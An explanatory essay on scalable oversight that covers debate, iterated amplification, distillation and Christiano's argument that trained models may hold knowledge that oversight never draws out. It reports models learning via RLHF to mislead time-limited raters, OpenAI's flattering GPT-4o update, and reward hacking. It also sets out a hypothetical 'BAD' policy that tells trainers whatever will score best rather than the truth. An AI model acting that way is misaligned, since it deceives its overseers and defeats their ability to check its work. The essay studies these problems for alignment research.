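# Debate and Iterated Amplification, and the Knowledge That Distilled Agents May Lack

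## The problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Debate and iterated amplification, which OpenAI researchers published in 2018, are proposals for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on such tasks. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of an AI model, and developers train the next model on the resulting answers. Paul Christiano, who helped devise both methods, argued in 2020 that neither is likely to suffice alone, because a model may build up knowledge that the procedure never puts into words. Researchers have since produced theorems, experiments and proposed remedies, but they have not settled the argument.

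### Demonstrations and ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a company trains a chatbot. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text. They fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations, which are ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. When the ratings ultimately come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People can't rate every response a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would prefer.

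Developers began using human ratings to train AI systems because demonstrations are expensive. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, point out that judging an answer is usually easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, and that a rater who compares two answers also conveys which is better. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI. Its example of an AI trained to write legal contracts of several thousand pages is useful for everything that follows.

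Demonstrations are hopeless here, since a law firm would have to write thousands of such contracts by hand. Ratings look more promising, but even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that one contract does what the client wanted. A lawyer with only an afternoon will rate what she can check in that time, such as familiar clauses, tidy cross-references and a confident summary at the front. She will give the same rating to a sound draft and one with a ruinous clause on page 2,300, so training won't favour the sound draft. If the ruinous draft also reads a little more smoothly, she will rate it higher and training will favour it.

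*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes this problem in terms of three rewards: the true reward (whether the answer is correct), the human reward (whether a person with limited time approves it), and the training reward (whether the reward model predicts approval). Training directly increases only the training reward. Correctness rises with it as long as raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they can't, a model can gain reward by becoming more convincing.

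Wen and colleagues also tried to observe this. They trained small models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three minutes per question or ten minutes per program to judge the results. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. In one reading setup, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

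Those figures deserve little weight. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to roughly 86–88% of the questions, and that the reward model never saw the stories at all. The critics reran one reading setup with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy after training rose from 49% to 72%, and the supposed misleading disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. When they used the newer model without the full stories, it learned little beyond guessing. They withheld the full text from both the model and its grader, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from each, though a grader that has not read the story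 can hardly reward anything except plausibility.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and trial results and released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

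### Work that no program can check

Some tasks don't need a human rater. A program can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, and a developer can use the result directly as a reward. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) call such tasks crisp, meaning that they have clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Some are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others people make systematic errors of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about these, because training on human approval there leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

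Most valuable professional work is fuzzy, including the contract, since no program can certify that several thousand pages achieve what a client meant. By late 2026, models do a good deal of such work. Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged that its work was often expert and that it came close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He also found that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, so they are harder to describe. That also makes the model's output difficult to rate.

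How uneven a model's work appears depends on who grades it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) observes that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it applies to people. This took more effort than running an ordinary benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for an employee. Epoch could establish this because its staff know the work thoroughly, and supervision is harder when no available grader does.

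Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), who interviewed him in November, reports in *Paul Christiano* that he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward) to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

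### Why not just give the rater an assistant?

AI can help with the rating or do all of it, and developers already use it this way to some extent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that labels from machines can be brittle or exploitable. The wrong kind of help can also make a human rater worse at the part of the job that matters.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from oversight-like tasks, such as spotting deceptive answers or unsafe plans. They chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Committees of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so they could have corrected many of its mistakes.

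Then the researchers gave raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second form of assistance, Google's Gemini split the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy rose by two points overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on Gemini's errors. The comparison was observational, and the raters were online workers rather than specialists, so assistance alone may not explain these drops. Still, splitting up tasks is central to iterated amplification, and on one of the datasets the model had pre-filled 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Whether AI help improves oversight depends a great deal on how it is arranged.

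### What success would look like

Shah and colleagues give the clearest statement of the target. They use the name amplified oversight for what most researchers call scalable oversight, and they define its goal for a single input and output of a superhuman system. A human should be able to give feedback as good as they would give if they

1. understood all the reasons behind the system's output, and
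2. could reflect without limit on the right decision.

This standard is very high. Feedback on the contract would have to match the verdict of a lawyer who knows why the AI chose each clause and has unlimited time to think it over. The standard also applies only to the feedback. A model trained on perfect feedback might still behave badly in situations unlike those in its training, which Shah and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

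Both methods try to approach this standard with a lawyer whose capacity is limited. *Amplification* makes the overseer, the person whose judgements supply the training signal, more capable by providing more time, helpers or copies of the model. Our lawyer might hand fifty pages to each of a hundred copies, ask each a narrow question about liability or payment, and combine their replies into a verdict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as getting the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier questions like these.

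Using a hundred copies and a lawyer for every contract is slow and expensive, so developers train one fast model to reproduce the whole team's verdicts. This step is called *distillation*, and the resulting model is a distilled agent. In the next round, the lawyer works with copies of this better model, and the cycle of amplification and distillation repeats.

In *debate*, one copy of the model defends the contract and another attacks it, and each earns reward for winning. The attacker can point to a few lines and say what is wrong with them, without having to explain several thousand pages.

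The *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides which side won. Here the judge is the lawyer, who reads the disputed lines and decides whether they defeat the client's purpose. The hope is that she can answer this small question correctly even though she could not have found the lines herself.

A method is *competitive* if it costs only slightly more than training the same system without safety measures, and the resulting system performs almost as well. If a safely trained drafter costs ten times as much as its rivals, or misses things that they catch, clients will switch to those rivals. Competitiveness is a large part of what Christiano wants from any solution, and AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he cares more about this than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do.

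### Time, reasoning and knowledge

The lawyer can fall short of DeepMind's standard in three ways, and the two methods do not cope equally well with all of them.

She may have *too little time*. An expert could check the contract in a year, but the deal closes on Friday. Amplification and debate suit this problem well, because amplification divides the reading and debate directs her to the disputed lines. Haste can also weaken later oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently and the developers count the approval as success. Training would then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would leave the next overseer with even less information.

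She may have *too little reasoning ability*. Even if she is told the year, she may not see that a definition in one annex and an exception in another together cancel the client's guarantee. The remedy is to cut the reasoning into steps small enough for her to check. How well that works depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often she carries out the check incorrectly, which are the two error rates *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses in its guarantees. It also depends on the steps being easier to judge than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as an open question for difficult research tasks.

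Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way of handling correlated errors when combining the pieces. Suppose ten copies of the model each review the same clause of the contract, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing its flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but it can be as high as one in ten if they tend to miss the same things. Independence is a poor assumption because copies of one model share their weights and training data.

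Or the lawyer may lack knowledge that the AI has, which is the hardest case for both methods. Suppose the drafting model has learned from a vast record of contracts and disputes that a certain phrase tends to end in litigation. The only support for this may be a great many weak correlations. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some of a system's reasons may be impossible to put into words, and hold that good oversight should take them into account anyway. But both methods inform the lawyer through statements, which are answers to subquestions in amplification and arguments in debate. More time lets her think longer about what the copies of the model have told her, and more copies let her combine more of it, but neither helps with a fact that no copy states. Developers cannot simply reward the copies for stating it, because checking the statement would require the knowledge she lacks. Her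 verdict then leaves the fact out, and training a distilled agent to reproduce her verdicts does not reward it for using the fact, even if the original drafting model relied on it in every contract it wrote.

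## Iterated amplification and its first experiment, on five algorithmic tasks

A lawyer who hands parts of a contract to copies of a model needs a model that can already read contracts. Iterated amplification is a way to train such a model. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) start with a model, X, that answers at random. They train X on the answers that an overseer, H, produces with the help of several copies of X. They call the combined system of H and these copies Amplify(H, X).

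### The training loop

A single round has four steps.

1. The overseer reads a question and asks a subquestion that would help her answer it.
2. The current model answers, and the overseer asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
3. The overseer combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer directly, without any subquestions.

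At first the model's replies are useless, so the overseer has to ignore them and answer the simplest questions alone. The model learns to copy those answers. She can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that the model gets right, and the model learns to answer those harder questions too. The gain in each round can be small. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, their answers are still worth imitating.

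*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, compares it to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A neural network suggests moves, a search explores where they lead and finds better ones (amplification), and the network then trains to predict what the search chose (distillation). The rules of Go determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside check, so the only standard for a good answer is how the overseer splits questions and combines the replies.

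A small example of the mechanism uses a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. In the permutation 1→3→5→2→4→1, the overseer has to find where 1 lands after four steps. She knows that four steps are two steps taken twice, so she asks the model where 1 lands after two steps, and it answers 5. She then asks where 5 lands after two steps, and it answers 4. Her answer to the original question is therefore 4, and that question and answer become a training example.

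The overseer never traced the whole path, and the model only had to know about two-step moves. Once it has learned to answer four-step questions directly, she can use it for eight steps: 1 goes to 4, and 4 goes to 2. Writing σ for one step, her whole method fits in two lines:

- for an even number of steps, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x));
- for an odd number, σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Errors on easy questions cause errors on harder ones. If the model gets 99% of two-step questions right and its mistakes are independent, the overseer gets about 98% of four-step questions right, because she needs two correct replies. A 32-step question depends on sixteen two-step answers, so accuracy falls to about 85%, even if distillation adds no errors of its own. Christiano and colleagues saw the same pattern in milder form. The model was always a little less accurate than the amplified overseer it was imitating, and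 the overseer was a little less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier ones they depended on. Both kept improving during training, since better answers to easier questions give better training examples for harder ones.

### A second model imitates the overseer

A person could not answer every question that training requires. Christiano and colleagues therefore record the overseer's decisions (which subquestions she asks and how she combines the replies) and train a second model, H′, to predict them. H′ then produces most of the training data in her place. It should need far fewer examples than X would to learn the task from scratch, because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers.

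All of these processes run at the same time. The overseer keeps supplying new examples of her decisions because X keeps changing and H′ has to handle replies it has not seen before. X learns from the overseer only indirectly, by imitating a system in which H′ imitates her, so a habit that H′ fails to pick up never reaches X.

Each training question is also split into only one layer of subquestions. H′ generates a few subquestions and X answers them directly, using what it learned in earlier rounds, so a full answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to each model. Splitting every subquestion again, down to single facts, would take exponentially more calls. At the end, the developers discard the tree of questions and keep X, which may reach the same answers in a quite different way.

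### Five tasks and a scripted overseer

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, gives defending a computer network as an example of a suitable task. A person cannot manage every detail of a large network's security, but she has the two abilities the method assumes. She can split the job into handling attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and combinations of the two, and she can judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

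The experiment was much simpler. Tasks beyond human ability were too hard for a prototype, so OpenAI used five problems that computer scientists already know how to solve, which let the researchers check the results. OpenAI left human overseers for later because they would add complications, and used a short hand-written program as the overseer instead.

| Task | What the model reads | Question | What the overseer can look up | Calls to the overseer |
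|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation of 64 items | Where does x land after k steps, for k up to 63? | Where one step leads | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function of two numbers, and 64 definitions that build on one another | What is the value of x? | One definition or one table entry | 6,000 |
| Union find | A 64-point network in separate pieces, each with one labelled point | What is the label in x's piece? | A random neighbour, whether two points connect, a point's label | 20,000 |
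| Shortest path | A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | A random neighbour, whether a link exists | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each six-digit binary string | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | The value of one string | 10,000 |

The shortest path task shows how an overseer can get better answers from a poor model. To find the first point on the route, the program queries X for one candidate, then gets a second by either querying X again or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. It checks that both candidates are neighbours of the starting point. If they are, it queries X for the remaining distance from each and keeps the one with the shorter distance. X can improve even if its first guesses are terrible, because comparing two candidates is easier than producing a good one.

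The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X first had to produce the training answers. Supervised learning used tens of millions of true answers, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer and no true answers to the questions it was learning to answer.

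This is a good result for the training loop, which could easily have failed because X's training target moved whenever X changed, and early mistakes might have compounded. The difference in the number of examples is less impressive than it looks, because the scripted overseer never made a mistake and its rules are so regular that H′ could learn them from a few thousand cases. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more examples, and they say the experiment does not show whether people can break down interesting problems.

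The experiment also could not have revealed missing knowledge, because every answer followed from facts in the input. When the overseer asked where one step from 3 leads, the correct answer came from the input and not from X. The researchers also generated each input at random, so even millions of true answers could teach a model only how to follow the next permutation, not what it contained. Supervised learning and amplification were two ways of teaching the same procedure, and neither gave a model facts that the other did not.

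A test for missing knowledge would need a different task. For example, each input could leave out a few arrows of the permutation, with the missing arrows following a subtle pattern across millions of examples. A model trained on true answers might learn the pattern and fill the gaps, but the overseer could not look up the missing arrows. In the 2018 experiment, the program returned a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. If it did the same here, X would also learn to return a question mark, even if it was capable of learning the pattern.

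### The limit: people consulting copies of themselves

If distillation worked perfectly, each new model would answer exactly as the amplified overseer did. After one round, X would answer as the overseer does alone. After two rounds, it would answer as she does when she can consult copies of herself, and after three, those copies could consult further copies. Christiano calls the infinite version of this tree of consultations HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

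HCH is the point at which further rounds change nothing, because X already answers as Amplify(H, X) would. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that a real system would reach it only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. The tree grows quickly. If each person asks three questions, the tenth layer below the top contains 59,049 people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* further idealises HCH by assuming that subanswers arrive immediately. If they took time, the whole tree would have to finish within the time allowed to the person at the top.

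Researchers use HCH, which nobody intends to build, to examine the goal of iterated amplification. Hubinger separates two questions about it. The first is whether the tree would give answers that people want. The second is whether a trained model would be trying to match the tree, or would have learned some other goal that produces the same answers during training. He also raises the possibility that some hard problems need intuitive flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. In that case, a perfect copy of HCH might be safe but still lose to less careful rivals.

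### Why alignment might survive each round

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* makes the safety argument one round at a time, using the example of a personal assistant. Training begins with a model that imitates a careful human assistant. A person then directs a team of copies of this model. Since each copy behaves as the human assistant would and a person is in charge, there is some hope that the team still serves its user. If the next model learns only to reproduce the team's decisions, it should serve the user too. The same reasoning applies to the next team and the next model. The model becomes more capable each round, but it learns only from a system that developers already have reason to trust.

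This works only if decomposition does, meaning that people can solve hard problems by delegating parts of them without introducing aims that nobody wanted. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example of well-meaning agents producing a bad result together. One group of agents wants to raise YouTube's revenue and proposes increasing views as a subgoal. Another group, given the subgoal without the reason for it, counts every view three times. A single strange argument might also lead a group of agents astray. When the FAQ appeared, it was still an open question in Christiano's programme how to make agents more capable without introducing such behaviour. Decomposition also assumes that somebody can find the false step in a bad argument, which debate researchers later had reason to doubt.

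Iterated amplification also works only if *distillation is faithful*, meaning that the new model keeps what mattered in the team's decisions and adds nothing harmful. Small losses can accumulate. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be about 37%. Experiments are needed to find out what a student model learns from its teacher's answers.

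The FAQ relies on oversight by the amplified team, rather than on imitation, to prevent this. It argues that the new model is stronger than the last one but much weaker than the amplified team, so the team can question the model about its reasons, examine a random sample of its decisions very thoroughly, and penalise it heavily for anything subversive. This oversight requires the model to describe its reasoning in terms the team can understand. The FAQ calls that a major open problem, and at the time Christiano was working on it more than on any other part of the programme.

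### Summarising novels a piece at a time

OpenAI researchers soon tried splitting up a task that no program could grade. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then a leading language model, to summarise novels. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

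People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts at each level. They could do this without reading the book, because they judged each summary only against the text or summaries the model had been given. Collecting the same data by having people read whole novels would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues took 40 popular books from 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries of it. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 more than 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 more than 15% of the time, but on average they scored well below the human summaries. The model's summaries of whole books scored lower than its work on any of the separate pieces, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text.

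In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The rating scheme could not reliably remove an error like this once it was in a low-level summary, because a higher-level summary that repeated it would be accurate by the raters' standard.

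A worse case is a theme that never appears in full in any one place. Suppose resentment between two characters builds through small details across the whole novel. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter's summary, so the model writing the final summary receives no evidence of the resentment, though a person reading the book from beginning to end would have noticed it. Here the loss comes from how the program split the task. A better split might recover some of it, for instance by having the model ask about the relationship in every chapter, but someone would first have to suspect that the relationship mattered.

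Wu and colleagues also left part of the method untested, because they split books in a fixed way and never trained a single model to summarize a whole book directly, which would have needed a far larger context window. Training on the upper levels of the tree was difficult. A model trained on only the first section of each tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on all levels, and the last model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

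### Splitting questions among people and models in 2026

Models now split questions themselves, which makes a different failure possible. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide each question into about nine subtasks. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, passed the rest (about a fifth) to online workers, and combined all the answers. The researchers tried this only on the questions where the model had been least confident, and compared the results with the majority answers of unassisted people.

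On 20 questions that required searching for facts, the combined system got 11 right, compared with 9 for unassisted people and 6 for the model alone. Supporters of decomposition would hope for this result, because the questions divide into separate facts and people could find some that the model could not. On 16 questions about long texts, the system's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unassisted people. This is little evidence that teamwork helped, because people received only 0.5% of the subtasks and the system did no better than the model alone.

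The bad results are more revealing, although the samples are just as small. On 12 graduate-level science questions, the system got 1 right, while unassisted people got 6. On 17 questions about deception, the system got none right, unassisted people got 9, and the model alone got 14, so the splitting destroyed an ability that the model already had. Xu and colleagues found that the model had divided up the subject of each conversation. If an AI was giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening. None of them was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so no worker had an opportunity to point it out, and the final step had nothing relevant to combine. The workers weren't experts and the study tried only one way of splitting, so a prompt that kept the original question in view might do much better. But an overseer relying on this system would have received a full set of answers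 with no sign that none of them addressed her question.

### A good answer that nobody picks out

Another way to amplify a model is to let it try several times and choose the best attempt. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) study this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They use no distillation, so the model's weights never change. They separate *coverage*, whether any of the attempts is correct, from *identifiability*, whether the available evidence is enough to tell a correct attempt from the others.

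The main experiment used 500 software repair tasks and a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. When the model made eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0%. The system had to choose among the attempts without the hidden tests, so it used other model calls to reject those that looked faulty and compare the rest in pairs. The attempt it selected was correct on 76.4% of tasks. On another 2.6%, at least one of the eight attempts was correct, but the system submitted an incorrect one.

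Selection was much harder with a different model, Qwen3.6-27B. The candidates included a correct repair for 79.2% of tasks, but the system picked one only 67.0% of the time. The researchers then gave the model that compared the candidates access to the rest of the software project, and the success rate rose to 69.6%. The candidates were the same, so the improvement came entirely from this access.

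More votes can make up for a weak judge, within limits. If a judge prefers the better of two candidates with probability ½ + σ, and its *r* votes are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most e^(−2rσ²). The judge's average edge over chance, σ, was 0.04 without access to the project and 0.09 with it. By this formula, bringing the error on one comparison below 1% takes about 1,440 votes without access and about 285 with it. These figures are optimistic, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The judge may also reliably prefer the wrong candidate on some pairs even though its average edge is positive, and on those pairs extra votes make the wrong choice more likely. If the judge has no information that bears on the difference between two candidates, σ is zero and voting doesn't help.

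A judge can choose only among the solutions the model proposes. In the main experiment, 89% of the tasks that the system still failed had no correct repair among the eight attempts. Doubling the number of attempts to sixteen raised coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct repair, only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues distinguish bad luck, which more attempts will eventually overcome, from a blind spot, where the model has no chance of producing a useful step. A finite number of failures cannot show which is responsible. Fixing a blind spot requires changing what the model proposes, because better judging and more attempts would still leave the overseer with only wrong answers to choose from.

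## Christiano's argument that some knowledge is never produced

In June 2020 Christiano described a way of losing knowledge that is harder to notice than a blind spot in a model's proposals. A model may have useful knowledge and rely on it constantly, yet no step of amplification turns that knowledge into an answer that a later model could learn from. His argument is informal, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that one of its gaps would allow a solution.

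Christiano's argument begins with a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed representation of what she is thinking, because her thoughts help explain her words. But training never compares that representation with anything, and the model has no output that describes it. Trainers can only learn about it indirectly, by asking the model what Alice would say in various situations.

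### Checking and transfer

Christiano counts information as accessible if people can get it in either of two ways. One is to check it directly, using other accessible information. For example, anyone can find out what Alice will say by waiting to hear it. Trainers can also run a randomised experiment to estimate what she would say if someone insulted her, but they can't do this for conditions that nobody can create. Some checks are easier than others, so for his purposes Christiano asks only whether people could test a claim even once during training.

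Facts can also become accessible through transfer. Suppose trainers find the simplest model that gets some accessible facts right. That model will probably output other things as well, and if it gets those right too, they also count as accessible. For example, the simplest way to predict tomorrow might be an accurate physical simulation, which could also predict next month.

Accessible information is the smallest set of facts that is closed under these two routes, meaning that checking and transfer, applied to facts in the set, never lead outside it. All other information is inaccessible. The definition specifies the smallest such set because the set of all facts is also closed. To build the smallest one, one starts with what people can observe, adds whatever they can check with its help, then adds whatever transfers from that, and repeats until nothing new turns up.

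Alice's thoughts are probably among the knowledge that is never produced. Nobody can check them, and the simplest model of her speech doesn't need to describe them in English. It may contain almost everything needed to understand her and still lack the last component, which would turn its internal representation into sentences. Christiano suspected the same of many ordinary facts. People can check what a bank statement shows but perhaps not how much money they really have, or whether an argument convinces them but not whether it is correct.

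Transfer is the less certain route. Christiano called it dicey and did not know whether long-range predictions were accessible. One reader objected that it made little sense to call a model's answers to uncheckable questions accessible, since they might well be false. Christiano replied that he meant only correct transfer. A model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made the weight accessible. The reader answered that correct transfer is not much use unless people know it is correct. That seems right, so information can be accessible by Christiano's definition without being safe to rely on.

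*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training a model to admit factual errors can make it more honest about other things. The researchers chose hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same false answer, so that its belief differed from the truth. Training it on admissions that matched the truth but not its belief mostly removed this wider honesty. Admissions that matched its belief but not the truth restored much of it. This is some evidence that honesty can spread beyond the training questions, but only if the labels agree with what the model believes. On questions where the model knows more than its trainers, the trainers cannot tell whether their labels match its beliefs.

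### M, M* and BAD

Christiano compares three models that training could produce. The original, M, answers checkable questions as well as it can and does nothing else. The second, M*, uses all of M's machinery and also explains what that machinery represents. The third, BAD, follows what he calls the instrumental policy, which is to answer every question with whatever will score best with the trainer, whether or not it is true.

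| Model | "What will Alice say?" | "Is Alice happy?" | What it needs beyond M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Its best prediction | No useful answer | Nothing |
| M* | Its best prediction | An account of how it represents her state of mind | A translator from its internal representation into words |
| BAD | Its best prediction | Whatever the trainer will find most believable | A rule that replaces each question with one about the trainer |

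Trainers want M*, which has to be at least somewhat more complex than M. If the simplest model already described Alice's thoughts, those thoughts would be accessible by transfer. The trainers therefore need a loss function L(x, y), which scores answer y to question x with lower scores better, and M must do worse on it than M*. This part of the task is easy, because they can require correct answers to checkable questions and consistent, plausible answers to the rest. M fails to give consistent, plausible answers because it has no machinery for producing credible stories about Alice's feelings.

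But BAD passes, because given a question x, it outputs the y for which it predicts the lowest L(x, y). The trainers see every score they give, so the scores are accessible information, which M is good at predicting. BAD only has to replace "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer to that question will my trainer like best?" and give the new question to M.

While M is weak, BAD may score badly because it will misjudge what the trainers want. Once M understands people and its own training about as well as a person would, BAD should score at least as well as M*. When trainers can check its answers, BAD gives true ones because those score best. Correct answers to checkable questions are therefore no evidence that the trainers have M* rather than BAD.

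### Why the score may not favour M*

If M* and BAD score equally well, something other than the score decides which one training produces. Christiano expects simplicity to favour BAD, which needs only a short rule, whereas M* needs a translator for everything that M represents. BAD may need more computation, however, because it works out what is true and then what to say, and just reporting the truth would take slightly less. Christiano did not see how to use this difference, because a general preference for the model that needs the least computation over the simplest one would probably make the results less competitive.

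Trainers' mistakes make the problem worse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a training objective based only on an agent's behaviour cannot directly reward exactly the answers the agent believes. Trainers can instead reward true answers, which under certain conditions amounts to rewarding honest ones. If some labels are wrong, whether this still works depends on whether the agent can predict the errors.

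Suppose trainers mislabel 5% of their questions. If the errors are random, even a model that only maximizes its score does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be true. M* and BAD then each match 95% of the labels. If the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, such as trainers always believing a confident financial summary, BAD can match every label while M* still matches only 95%, so training pushes towards BAD.

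*Introduction to inaccessible information* gives an example of a true explanation that looks wrong. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today because he refuses it every third day. It would sound much more sensible to say that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold. A grader who does not know Bob will reward this false explanation, and from a few thousand such judgements the model learns what graders find sensible.

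### Why decomposition does not supply the missing facts

The argument so far applies to any training that judges a model by its outputs. In iterated amplification, the overseer builds her answers from pieces she understands, and the model only has to copy them. Christiano concluded that even this process would eventually run into inaccessible knowledge that amplification never produces, and that such knowledge therefore never reaches the distilled agents.

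Christiano originally stated this step very briefly, and this paragraph fills it in. A fact can enter the overseer's answer because she already knows it, looks it up, or derives it from the replies to her subquestions. Those replies come from a model trained on earlier answers of the same kind. If the first model was untrained, as in the 2018 experiment, every fact in the system goes back to something an overseer knew, looked up or derived. A modern developer would start with a model that has already learned a great deal, and its copies' replies might include some of that knowledge unprompted, but the overseer would still need a reason to believe them.

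The only justification for much useful knowledge is its track record. Scientific hypotheses can be like this, but they worried Christiano less than intuitions did, because they are usually simple enough to write down and test. A programmer may feel that some code will be hard to maintain, or a person may sense that one tower of cards is steadier than another. If asked why, they can say little more than that the feeling is one of many intuitions they have built up over years, and that these have mostly turned out right. Breaking the question into parts does not help, because the intuition was not built from parts that anyone could state.

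Debate has the same difficulty. A debater that has learned that a certain phrase in a contract leads to trouble can say so, but its opponent can deny it, and neither has evidence to show the judge. She will decide on some other ground, and her decision will determine which debater is rewarded.

Christiano had called limits of this kind obstructions in *capability amplification*, which he first posted in 2016. An obstruction is a division of all possible models into two groups such that one round of amplification never lifts a model in the lower group to the level of any model in the upper one. More rounds cannot help, since each starts and ends in the lower group.

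Christiano's example is a person whose brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value is to read the string to her, one bit a second. If amplification has a day for each answer, she can hear at most 86,400 bits, so no procedure can find the value for a string of 100,000. Extra copies of her don't help, because none of them can hear the whole string in time, and because the rule is random, the values of shorter strings can't be used to work out those of longer ones. The 2020 argument differs in that the knowledge is in the trained model rather than the person, and the obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to elicit it rather than a lack of time.

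Wei Dai, commenting on the 2020 argument, had trouble seeing how inaccessible information and amplification were related, and asked for more examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce. As an example, Christiano said that people might one day ask such a system which action would leave them best placed to flourish in the long run. The answer depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating the person asking. A model's knowledge of these things may depend on internal features that only trial and error has validated, and neither checking nor transfer would reveal them.

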